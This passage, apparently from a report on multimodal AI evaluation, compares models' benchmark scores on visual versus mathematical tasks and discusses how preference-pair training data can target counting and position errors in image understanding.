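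A stricter measure requires a model to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. On this measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but 69.9% on visual ones. With less reasoning, its mathematical score fell to 55.1%, but its visual score fell only to 66.8%. More reasoning evidently does little to correct mistakes in reading the image.

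Tasks that require a model to look at an image repeatedly can be much harder. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 such tasks (about 11%), while people solved 96% on average. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

More than half of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* concerned positions and counts, which Object HalBench and AMBER's description scores do not measure. Preference pairs can target such errors directly, as VaPR's do when the two answers differ only in a number or a position. Pairs whose answers differ only in which objects they mention provide little training signal for counting or locating objects.
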